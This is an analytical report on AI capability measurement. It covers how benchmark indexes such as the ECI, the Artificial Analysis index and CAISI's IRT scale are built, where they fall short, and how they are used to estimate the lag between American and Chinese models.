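CAISI has the result of every task because it runs the tests itself. Epoch AI covers many more models by using overall benchmark scores, including those that others publish. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. The benchmark results come from Epoch AI's own tests, public leaderboards and, mainly for older benchmarks, developers. Most combinations of model and benchmark have no result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

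The index predicts a model's total score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that sets how fast scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability near its own level, but stronger and weaker models soon bunch up near 100% or 0%.

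Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a 90% interval for its position relative to those two. One calculation fits all the values, so new results for some models can slightly change the ECI of a model that nobody has retested.

Epoch AI adjusts the raw scores in two ways before it fits the index. The first adjustment removes the benefit of guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing earns 25%, a score of 80% becomes (80 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 73%. The second adjustment allows for faulty questions. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for its three easier tiers, so the highest fair score is 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes 40/57, or 70%. This correction assumes that models fail the faulty problems. Some models passed broken tasks on SWE-bench Verified because they had memorized the answers,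 and if the same happened on FrontierMath, the adjusted score would be too high.

When a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different effort settings or hosts, Epoch AI uses the highest. This prevents a host that cuts off long answers from lowering an open-weight model's score. However, two ECI scores can reflect very different amounts of computation, for example when one model was tested at maximum effort and the other only at medium. A single model's scores on different benchmarks may also come from different settings.

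Taking the highest score also favours models with more results to choose from. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as Lambert found on GPQA, the best of four will average about 1.5 points above the model's usual score. Repeated runs reduce this effect of luck, and Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond. But they don't reduce the advantage of a model that has been tested with more settings. An ECI score is therefore best read as a summary of a model's highest scores, and is a poor guide to what a customer would get from any one setup or at any one price.

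The index doesn't seem to depend much on which benchmarks Epoch AI selected. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with a capability measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. But these models span a period of rapid progress, and almost any sensible measure would rank the newest above the oldest. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the two measures agree on close rivals released in the same month.

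### Fixed weights and human votes

Artificial Analysis avoids the problem of missing scores by giving every model the same tests. The current version of its index, 5.0.1, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights itself, whereas the ECI derives each benchmark's influence from the data. Ten extra points on FrontierCode, which has a weight of 15%, add 1.5 points to the index, while the same gain on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, adds 0.5.

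One of the nine tests, AA-Briefcase, has no natural percentage score. Models carry out business projects, AI judges compare their work in pairs or check it against a list of criteria, and the results become a chess-style Elo rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a value between 0 and 1. Because the test has a stated weight of 15%, a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. The test's influence on the index depends on the divisor as well as the weight.

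Index points don't correspond to fixed odds. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5 at 55 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44, but this doesn't mean DeepSeek's model is 80% as capable, because easier tests would have moved both scores closer to 100.

The index also restarts with each major version, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol's score could fall so far between July and September. Minor updates can change scores too. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), an August update that replaced the AI graders raised them slightly. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, therefore stores the date of every score he copies from the site. The ECI can add a new benchmark without restarting, as long as enough models have been tested on both the new benchmark and the older ones.

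Human-preference sites such as LMArena use a similar formula to rate models from visitors' votes, with the opponent taking the place of the task. The chance that model A wins a vote against model B is a logistic function of the difference between their ratings. On the usual Elo scale, 400 points again mean ten times the odds, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes, leaving ties aside. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* covers both methods as part of the foundations of measurement.

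CAISI's "IRT-Estimated Elo" scores are not interchangeable with these vote-based ratings, despite the similar label, because they measure whether a model solved a task rather than whether visitors liked its answers. A version tuned for conversation can also rank far above the ordinary one in votes, as the Llama 4 Maverick dispute showed. Votes may be more useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but they are weak evidence of which model can repair a program.

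### One number for several abilities

Using a single scale means assuming that a model that is better at one kind of task is better at the others too. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing their fit's predicted scores with the real ones. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. But the errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different skills. They also cite Burnham, who found a second dimension underlying the scores and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

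In its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted one scale to all its benchmarks and another to its cyber benchmarks alone. GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2 on the overall scale and with Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, on the cyber scale. Epoch AI also publishes separate scales for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, re-estimating each model's capability from the benchmarks in that field (*Domain-specific ECI*). A single-field scale is more useful to a buyer with one use in mind, although it rests on fewer results.

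Critics sometimes point out that models with equal scores get different questions right. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Pairs of models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions.

Such disagreement matters to a researcher who uses a model to label data, but it doesn't refute a single scale. IRT predicts only the probability of a correct answer, so even two models with the same ability would disagree on some questions. If each had a 70% chance on every question, independently of the other, only one would be right on 42% of them. Disagreements that cluster by subject, like the errors Ho and colleagues found, would be better evidence against a single scale.

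Another objection applies to more complex versions of IRT, such as the two-parameter model. This model gives each task a slope as well as a difficulty, so tasks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply count for more. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can then have different abilities, which would seem wrong to anyone who defines ability as the share of questions answered correctly. In practice, the difference can be tiny. Bulut fitted both the simpler and two-parameter models to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and their ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995.

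### Few models, many tasks

AI benchmarks often have thousands of tasks and a few dozen models, whereas a school exam may have fifty questions and thousands of students. CAISI's fit used 35 models, so it estimated each task's difficulty from at most 35 models' results. With one attempt per model, the standard error of that estimate would be at least 0.34 units, or about 59 CAISI points, even for a task that half the models solve. The fit estimated each model's ability from far more results, and errors in the difficulties partly cancel out. They cancel less well when models have taken different tasks, which is when IRT is most needed.

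Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied the problem by simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They generated artificial results using realistic task difficulties and spreads of ability from six widely used benchmarks, so they knew the true values. They then tried to recover those values with three versions of IRT and four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

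Across 18,000 conditions, classical methods were sometimes impossible to run on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates for individual tasks when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Real leaderboards often have both problems, with a cluster of leading models and a long tail of older ones.

These findings don't mean that every IRT scale is unreliable, and Jiang and colleagues set out to identify when such methods can be trusted. Following their advice, Bulut simulated leaderboards similar to the real ones, with 15 models and 6 harnesses, and fitted them with the same software. The estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 with the true ones, and the estimated difficulties at 0.96. This shows that the calculation works if the IRT model's assumptions are right, but it doesn't test whether they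 are right for real AI models.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests when many of them are closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 open-weight models to estimate the difficulty of 14,042 questions, but only 869 of the models were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of family and size. Splitting the models randomly into two groups of 500 produced two sets of difficulty estimates that correlated at 0.992. Because both groups contained close relatives of the same models, this correlation is weaker evidence than it appears that the estimates would apply to a new model family.

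### Missing scores and unequal setups

IRT can correct for a model having taken harder tests than its rivals, but not for a developer having published only the tests on which its model did well. A developer might run ten equally hard tests, on which its model averages 50%, and publish only the four best results, which average 60%. A fit to those four results would overestimate the model's ability by 0.41 units, or about 70 CAISI points.

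Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this risk. Epoch AI reduces it by adding results from its own tests and independent leaderboards, which are published whether good or bad. It also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores near the extremes give little information about a model's ability.

Even without selective reporting, scores aren't missing at random. Evaluators usually run the newest and hardest benchmarks on only a few leading models. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, since most of the available scores are close to zero. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of its CTF-Archive hacking tasks and used IRT to estimate a full score of 32%. Such an estimate is sound if, after allowing for difficulty, the tasks that were run are typical of the full set. It would be too high if, for example, the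 model was unusually weak at the kinds of task left out.

The formula for estimating ability has no term for the harness or token budget, so any difference in elicitation that helps a model on most tasks raises its estimate. For example, GPT-5.4 nano's gain on SWE-bench Pro from moving to Codex would be equivalent to at least 100 points on CAISI's scale, even though the weights are the same. CAISI guards against this by using one harness and one set of token budgets for all models, so its scores have the strengths and weaknesses of any shared-harness comparison.

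When a scale combines results from many sources, testing one model with a better setup can also change other models' scores on that scale. In the invented table, suppose Ibis had taken the medium test in a better harness and scored 50% instead of 27%. The medium test would look easier, so Wren's 73% would be less impressive. A least-squares fit to the six test scores, on the log-odds scale, would cut Wren's lead over Ibis from 2 units to 1.33. Plover's lead over Ibis would fall from 1 unit to 0.67, even though Plover never took the medium test and neither Wren nor Plover was retested.

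Results for each task would help analysts find such problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them, partly because they show whether individual questions work as intended. Epoch AI uses total scores because many benchmarks don't come with task-level results. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions would be the same.

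Task-level files can contain errors. Bulut found that the public file for one Gemini 3 Pro run marked every task as failed, although the run's reported score was 69.6%. Only 41 of the 168 runs had a reported score to check the files against.

### Separate abilities for model and harness

If the harness affects the score, an analyst can add it to the formula. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, gave the model and the harness an ability each and made the chance of success the logistic function of

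model ability + harness ability − task difficulty

This also creates more links between leaderboards. Two leaderboards rarely include the same pairing of model and harness, but they often include the same model with different harnesses. That model can still link the two leaderboards if other results show how much each harness contributes. The researchers linked four coding benchmarks this way: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a test of making programs faster.

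The method was tested by hiding the results of some model-harness pairings and predicting which tasks each pairing would solve. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions scored 0.930, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on each task's average solve rate scored 0.852, so knowing the model and harness helped, but most of the predictive power came from knowing which tasks were hard. Predictions were much worse for a benchmark whose results were left out of the fit. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score was 0.696, compared with 0.913 when the fit included that benchmark's results.

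In Bulut's later analysis, the harness term helped less. For 36 hidden model-harness pairings on SWE-bench Verified, a similar method's predicted pass rates were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 for simply averaging the same model's runs in other harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the method did slightly better, with an error of 4.1 points against 4.9 for the simple average.

The method is better supported as a way to compare models. Bulut estimated the abilities of 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without using any of their runs in the Terminus-2 harness. These estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' abilities in Terminus-2. As with the ECI, a correlation this high across models of very different ability doesn't guarantee that two models of similar ability are ranked correctly.

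Adding the two abilities assumes that a good harness helps every model equally. Bulut's tests rejected this assumption on both leaderboards, although the departures were small on average. Some were large. A harness from the software company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o scored 26% in it, compared with 38 to 39% in two other harnesses. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail more often as companies train models alongside their own harnesses.

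Once a leaderboard has reliable estimates of how difficult its tasks are, evaluators can place a new system on its scale with far fewer tasks. After each result, a program updates its estimate of the system's ability and picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to that estimate, since a task the system has an even chance of solving is the most informative. Bulut tested this procedure on past SWE-bench Verified runs. After 25 tasks, the procedure predicted the pass rate on all 500 to within 3.2 percentage points on average. Ge and colleagues put the cost of an average full run at $350 to $500, so evaluators could use the savings to test the same model in several harnesses.

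## Comparing American and Chinese models

A common scale lets evaluators measure the gap between two groups of models in time as well as in points. The frontier lag is the time between one group's best model reaching a capability level and the other group's best model reaching it. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, with benchmark results that put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI tested the same weights and found them about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

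### Where DeepSeek V4 Pro falls behind

Most of the disagreement comes from the last three rows of CAISI's results. GPT-5.5 ran at xhigh effort, and the other two models ran at max.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
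| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated | 39 |

On the first six tests, DeepSeek's model beats Opus 4.6 four times and trails it by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-bench Verified. The two models are about level on these six, as DeepSeek's own results suggest. On the last three tests, which DeepSeek's report doesn't include, its model trails Opus by 14 to 17 points. These three also carry a lot of weight because CAISI counts each field equally. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test in the table, counts as much as the three mathematics tests together.

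The near-parity in mathematics is weak evidence that DeepSeek has caught up in that field. The problems come from high-school competitions, and a test on which all three models score above 90% can't reveal a large lead. FrontierMath is much harder. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model did worse on FrontierMath than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro, according to the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

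Contamination could explain part of the pattern. A model can't easily have learned the answers to PortBench, which CAISI has never published, or to the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, which only a few outside parties may have seen. But the widest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 security challenges. DeepSeek's model may simply be weaker at this kind of work. The 32% also needs some caution, because CAISI estimated part of it from its fitted scale, and that part can't independently support the scale.

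Models from two other Chinese companies show a similar pattern. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on the SMT mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but 40% on the hacking test Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 74%. In July 2026, CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 36 points behind on PortBench.

### Turning scores into months

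To calculate a lag, an analyst plots each country's record-setting models by release date and finds when American models reached the Chinese model's score. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier. If American models took about eight months to gain that much, they gained roughly 57 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek's score changes the lag by only about half a month, while the analyst's choices can change it by far more.

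American models rarely have exactly the same score as the Chinese model they are compared with. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting from the release of the weaker model gives a lag of 5.3 months, and counting from the stronger one gives 4.4 months. Fitting a straight line to each country's record-setting models gives 6.1 months. This reduces the effect of when individual models happened to be released, but it would also hide a real change of pace.

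The two approaches can differ by months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, report that the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been 8 ECI points and four months behind the best closed ones on average. They compare the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months:

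8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

The estimated lag depends just as much on the slope of the trend line. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same 8-point gap would be a lag of 16 months. CAISI starts its July trend lines with o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, so the slower period doesn't affect their slopes.

The measured gap also depends on which dates are used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open model and the first closed model that matched it on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on July 27, but counting to its announcement on July 16 gives 84 days. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the figure had risen to 93 days,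 although neither model had changed, because Raschka was counting to the later date.

Changes to the tests make it hard to tell whether a lag is shrinking. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months and two months less than DeepSeek's. CAISI's July results omit ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst, and include a new hacking test. The shorter lag could come from a better model, a different set of tests or both. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, objects to judging every period by one fixed set of benchmarks. It compares open and closed models era by era, which suits the tests to the models but makes it harder to draw a single trend line.

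### How CAISI ran the tests

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before the May evaluation, so it couldn't drop a test because DeepSeek did well on it. It used one harness and the same weighted-token budgets for every model. It ran the downloaded weights on servers it rented, which avoided differences between hosts, and followed DeepSeek's recommendations for the context window, output limit, temperature, system prompt and reasoning effort. As a check, it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score.

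That check makes a faulty server an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it tests only short questions. PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond use long tasks whose results depend on the harness, and in other studies, changing the harness has raised or lowered Chinese models' scores by tens of points. A different harness might therefore narrow those two gaps, but it probably wouldn't close the whole lag. DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness, and CAISI doesn't list ARC-AGI-2 among the tests that used that harness.

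CAISI's test conditions also differ somewhat between models. In the July evaluation, it tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards (filters outside the model) switched off. It did not change any model's trained-in tendency to refuse.

Switching off the filters makes sense for comparing weights, because downloaded Chinese models come without them. The results are less useful to customers, who can't buy the American models without filters. The public versions would probably score lower on hacking tasks. Safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by about five points, but no comparable figure exists for CAISI's tests. The May report on DeepSeek doesn't specify how the American models' safeguards were set.

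CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 (FP8) instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai itself seems to serve the 8-bit one. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on two tests to check that the compression hadn't lowered performance much. For mathematics, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Using this prompt favours the Chinese model, so the differences in treatment don't all help the American models.

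### What DeepSeek costs to run

CAISI also looked for an American model of similar ability and price. It ruled out models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini remained. Their scores on CAISI's scale, 800 for DeepSeek's model and 749 for OpenAI's, are too close to show which is more capable. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

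The prices per million tokens help explain why the cheaper model depends on the task.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for reading new text but only a fifth as much for rereading cached text, so its prices suit long sessions. An agent that reads 300,000 tokens of new text, rereads 9.7 million cached tokens and writes 100,000 would cost about $1.01 with DeepSeek and $1.40 with GPT-5.4 mini, if both use the same number of tokens.

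CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This keeps the work comparable, but it leaves out the cost of each model's failed attempts. The comparison also excludes PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons, and it doesn't help a buyer whose tasks need a model as capable as GPT-5.5.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

*The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models, including Claude Fable. According to scaling01, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 covered cybersecurity.

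A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint test in that field, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its main benchmark, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder gives an average of 76% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not gain it on any.

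The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off, as in CAISI's July report.

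Both tests support the conclusion that K3 was well behind the newest American models at hacking. The institutes' estimate of its overall cyber ability is much less certain. It rests on ExploitBench alone because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run. Estimates for other models draw on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work, so the institutes gave K3 a wider margin of error.

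In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 16 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by 5 on CTF-Archive, so estimating overall ability from a single cyber test can be misleading. A wider margin of error allows for the small number of tasks, but it may not allow for a model that is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers.

The same model can score differently on the same benchmark in two evaluations. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report, with a margin of 0.9 points, and 24.4% in the joint report. Small differences between the two reports are therefore unreliable, but this 3-point difference is much smaller than the 44-point gap between K3 and the American leaders.

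K3 looks much closer to slightly older American models. In CAISI's July report, Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, which are 6 and 9 points above K3's later result. Both models came out less than three months before K3. So a large gap in points can correspond to a fairly short gap in time when the leading models have just improved quickly.

### A government judging its rivals

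CAISI has a conflict of interest. It describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI also relies on tests that outsiders can't inspect.

Chinese critics object to the political purpose of such assessments. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translates a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, with an introduction by editors of the Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng*. CNAS puts China 3 to 12 months behind and wants the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The editors reply that the report starts from American interests and a confrontational way of thinking. They say its list of threats serves to lobby the American state to suppress China,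 and they warn readers not to take it as objective fact.

They criticize CNAS rather than CAISI's measurements, but a test written by one side of a rivalry invites the same suspicion. Fixing the benchmarks in advance and reproducing a DeepSeek score remove some opportunities for bias. Anyone with enough computing power can also download the weights and repeat the public tests. PortBench remains a problem. CAISI said in May that it would publish a detailed description, but its July report contains only a short one. A detailed description would help, but outsiders would still need a way to check the tasks and scoring without making them public.

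Some of CAISI's findings favor Chinese models, which counts against the theory that it simply wants them to look bad. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American equivalent, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and resisted attempts to hijack it better than other open-weight models.

Outside evidence also supports the difference between public and private tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and finds that open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. These figures are for open models in general, and the private tests may cover different skills. Still, they make it less likely that CAISI's eight-month gap comes from PortBench alone.

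DeepSeek's more flattering results aren't unusual for an AI company, either. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compares 194 scores reported by developers with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), and this gap didn't differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. Comparing two companies' own scores may therefore be fairer than relying on either score alone, as long as both companies chose their benchmarks in similar ways.

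### Why estimates range from one month to fourteen

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model that set a record on the ECI was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models were 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Edwards and Emberson report a gap of 4 months, but their figure covers a later period and compares open models with closed ones regardless of country, so it doesn't show that the gap between American and Chinese models has nearly halved.

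Comparing American with Chinese models overlaps with comparing closed with open ones, but the two comparisons aren't the same. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through an API, and some American companies release open weights. In Raschka's December figures, Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. China was therefore about three months ahead in open weights but still behind overall.

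Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the index used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the look-back method to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and scaling01 does so for Kimi K3. The table gives the lags at release in months. The CAISI figure for GLM-5.2 is based on the release date of the model CAISI considers its equal.

| Model | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | ECI | CAISI |
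|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 | – | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | – | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 | – |

scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of its weight in July, and it doesn't adjust for difficulty as the ECI does. CAISI gives hacking and abstract reasoning a large share of the total, and DeepSeek did badly on both. A company that wants help with office work can reasonably pay more attention to the shorter lag. For a government worried about cyberattacks, CAISI's tests are more relevant.

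News reports often give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed". The same article cites Bloomberg Intelligence, whose figure fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The two sources' figures for the spring differ widely. SPAR found gaps from 1.4% to 6.8% in March by changing only the method.

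Percentage differences between scores are meaningful only if the scale has a natural zero, and CAISI's scale doesn't have one. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260, but if CAISI had set its zero point 1,000 points lower, the scores would be 1,800 and 2,260, and the gap would be 20%.

A gap in points can also widen again quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index on September 1, and notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models account for some of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also moved to a harder version of its index, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

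### Chinese assessments and the language of the test

Chinese experts disagree with CAISI more about the size of the gap than about where it lies. Yu Xiaohui used to head the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. China Daily reports that Yu told an interviewer Chinese models were broadly comparable with leading foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. This fits the table for DeepSeek V4 Pro quite well. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, puts the gap at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. The article gives no test results for either expert's opinion.

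The Shanghai AI Laboratory's October study of harnesses included models from both countries. In a suitable harness, China's MiniMax M3 roughly matched GPT-5.5 on the SWE-bench tasks and beat it on LOCA-Bench, though the laboratory didn't set out to rank the models.

Yu also said that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. None of the nine tests in CAISI's DeepSeek table is aimed at such tasks, so the eight-month lag may not apply to a company that works mainly in Chinese.

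The language of a prompt can change a model's behaviour as well as its ability. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how often the answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. They agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese, 7% in English, and less often in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have called the model relatively uncensored. These results don't show whether the model solves problems better or worse in Chinese. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 covered only cyber tasks, so it provides no evidence about the effect of language.

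### Models that labs have not released

All these lags depend on release dates, but a company may finish a model months before the public can use it. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A Chinese lab reaches the same level in September and releases its model in October. The real lag is eight months, but the release dates give six. In general,

lag between releases = real lag + Chinese release delay − American release delay

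If American and Chinese labs wait equally long to release their models, the delays cancel out. scaling01 thinks that American labs test for safety more thoroughly and that this could make the real lag about a month longer than release dates suggest. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models. Outsiders usually can't measure either side's delays.

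Claude Mythos Preview is a rare case in which some of the dates are known. Anthropic's employees had access to a version by February 24, 2026, though it may not have been the final one. Selected organisations received the model on April 7. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about equally capable, was released to the public on June 9. An analyst could reasonably use any of these dates, but the first and last are 105 days apart, which is longer than the entire lag Raschka gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

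Evaluators need to specify which models they count as the frontier. CAISI's May chart covers publicly released models, while its July results include Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview raises the best American score on ExploitBench from 41% to 57%.

The gap can also be measured by how long China will take to match today's best American model. In July, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese ECI scores and projected that China would reach Mythos Preview's estimated level in March 2027, 11 months after that model's limited release. The 90% range began in late December 2026. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 by November 4, about seven months after Mythos Preview came out. This suggests that the trend may have underestimated Chinese progress, though it doesn't disprove the forecast because the indexes differ.

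## What evaluators disclose, and who runs the tests

CAISI published the benchmarks, token budgets and effort settings behind the eight-month lag it found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so readers can debate that finding. Most scores come with much less information about how they were produced.

### A minimum record

To compare two scores, a reader needs about a dozen facts about each. The table lists these facts and shows whether each appears in OpenAI's November headline that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, or in OpenAI's note about the nine tasks missing from Fable's results. "Neither" means the fact is in neither the headline nor the note.

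| Item | What to record | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the score is for a model, a product or the best setup found | Headline gives only the size of the lead |
| Snapshot and host | Exact model identifier, and whose servers ran it | Headline gives only the model names |
| Date | When the tests ran | Neither |
| Effort | The setting for each model | Neither |
| Harness | Name and version | Neither |
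| Tools | What the model could use, including the internet | Neither |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and attempts | Neither |
| Task list | Tasks run and tasks left out | Note |
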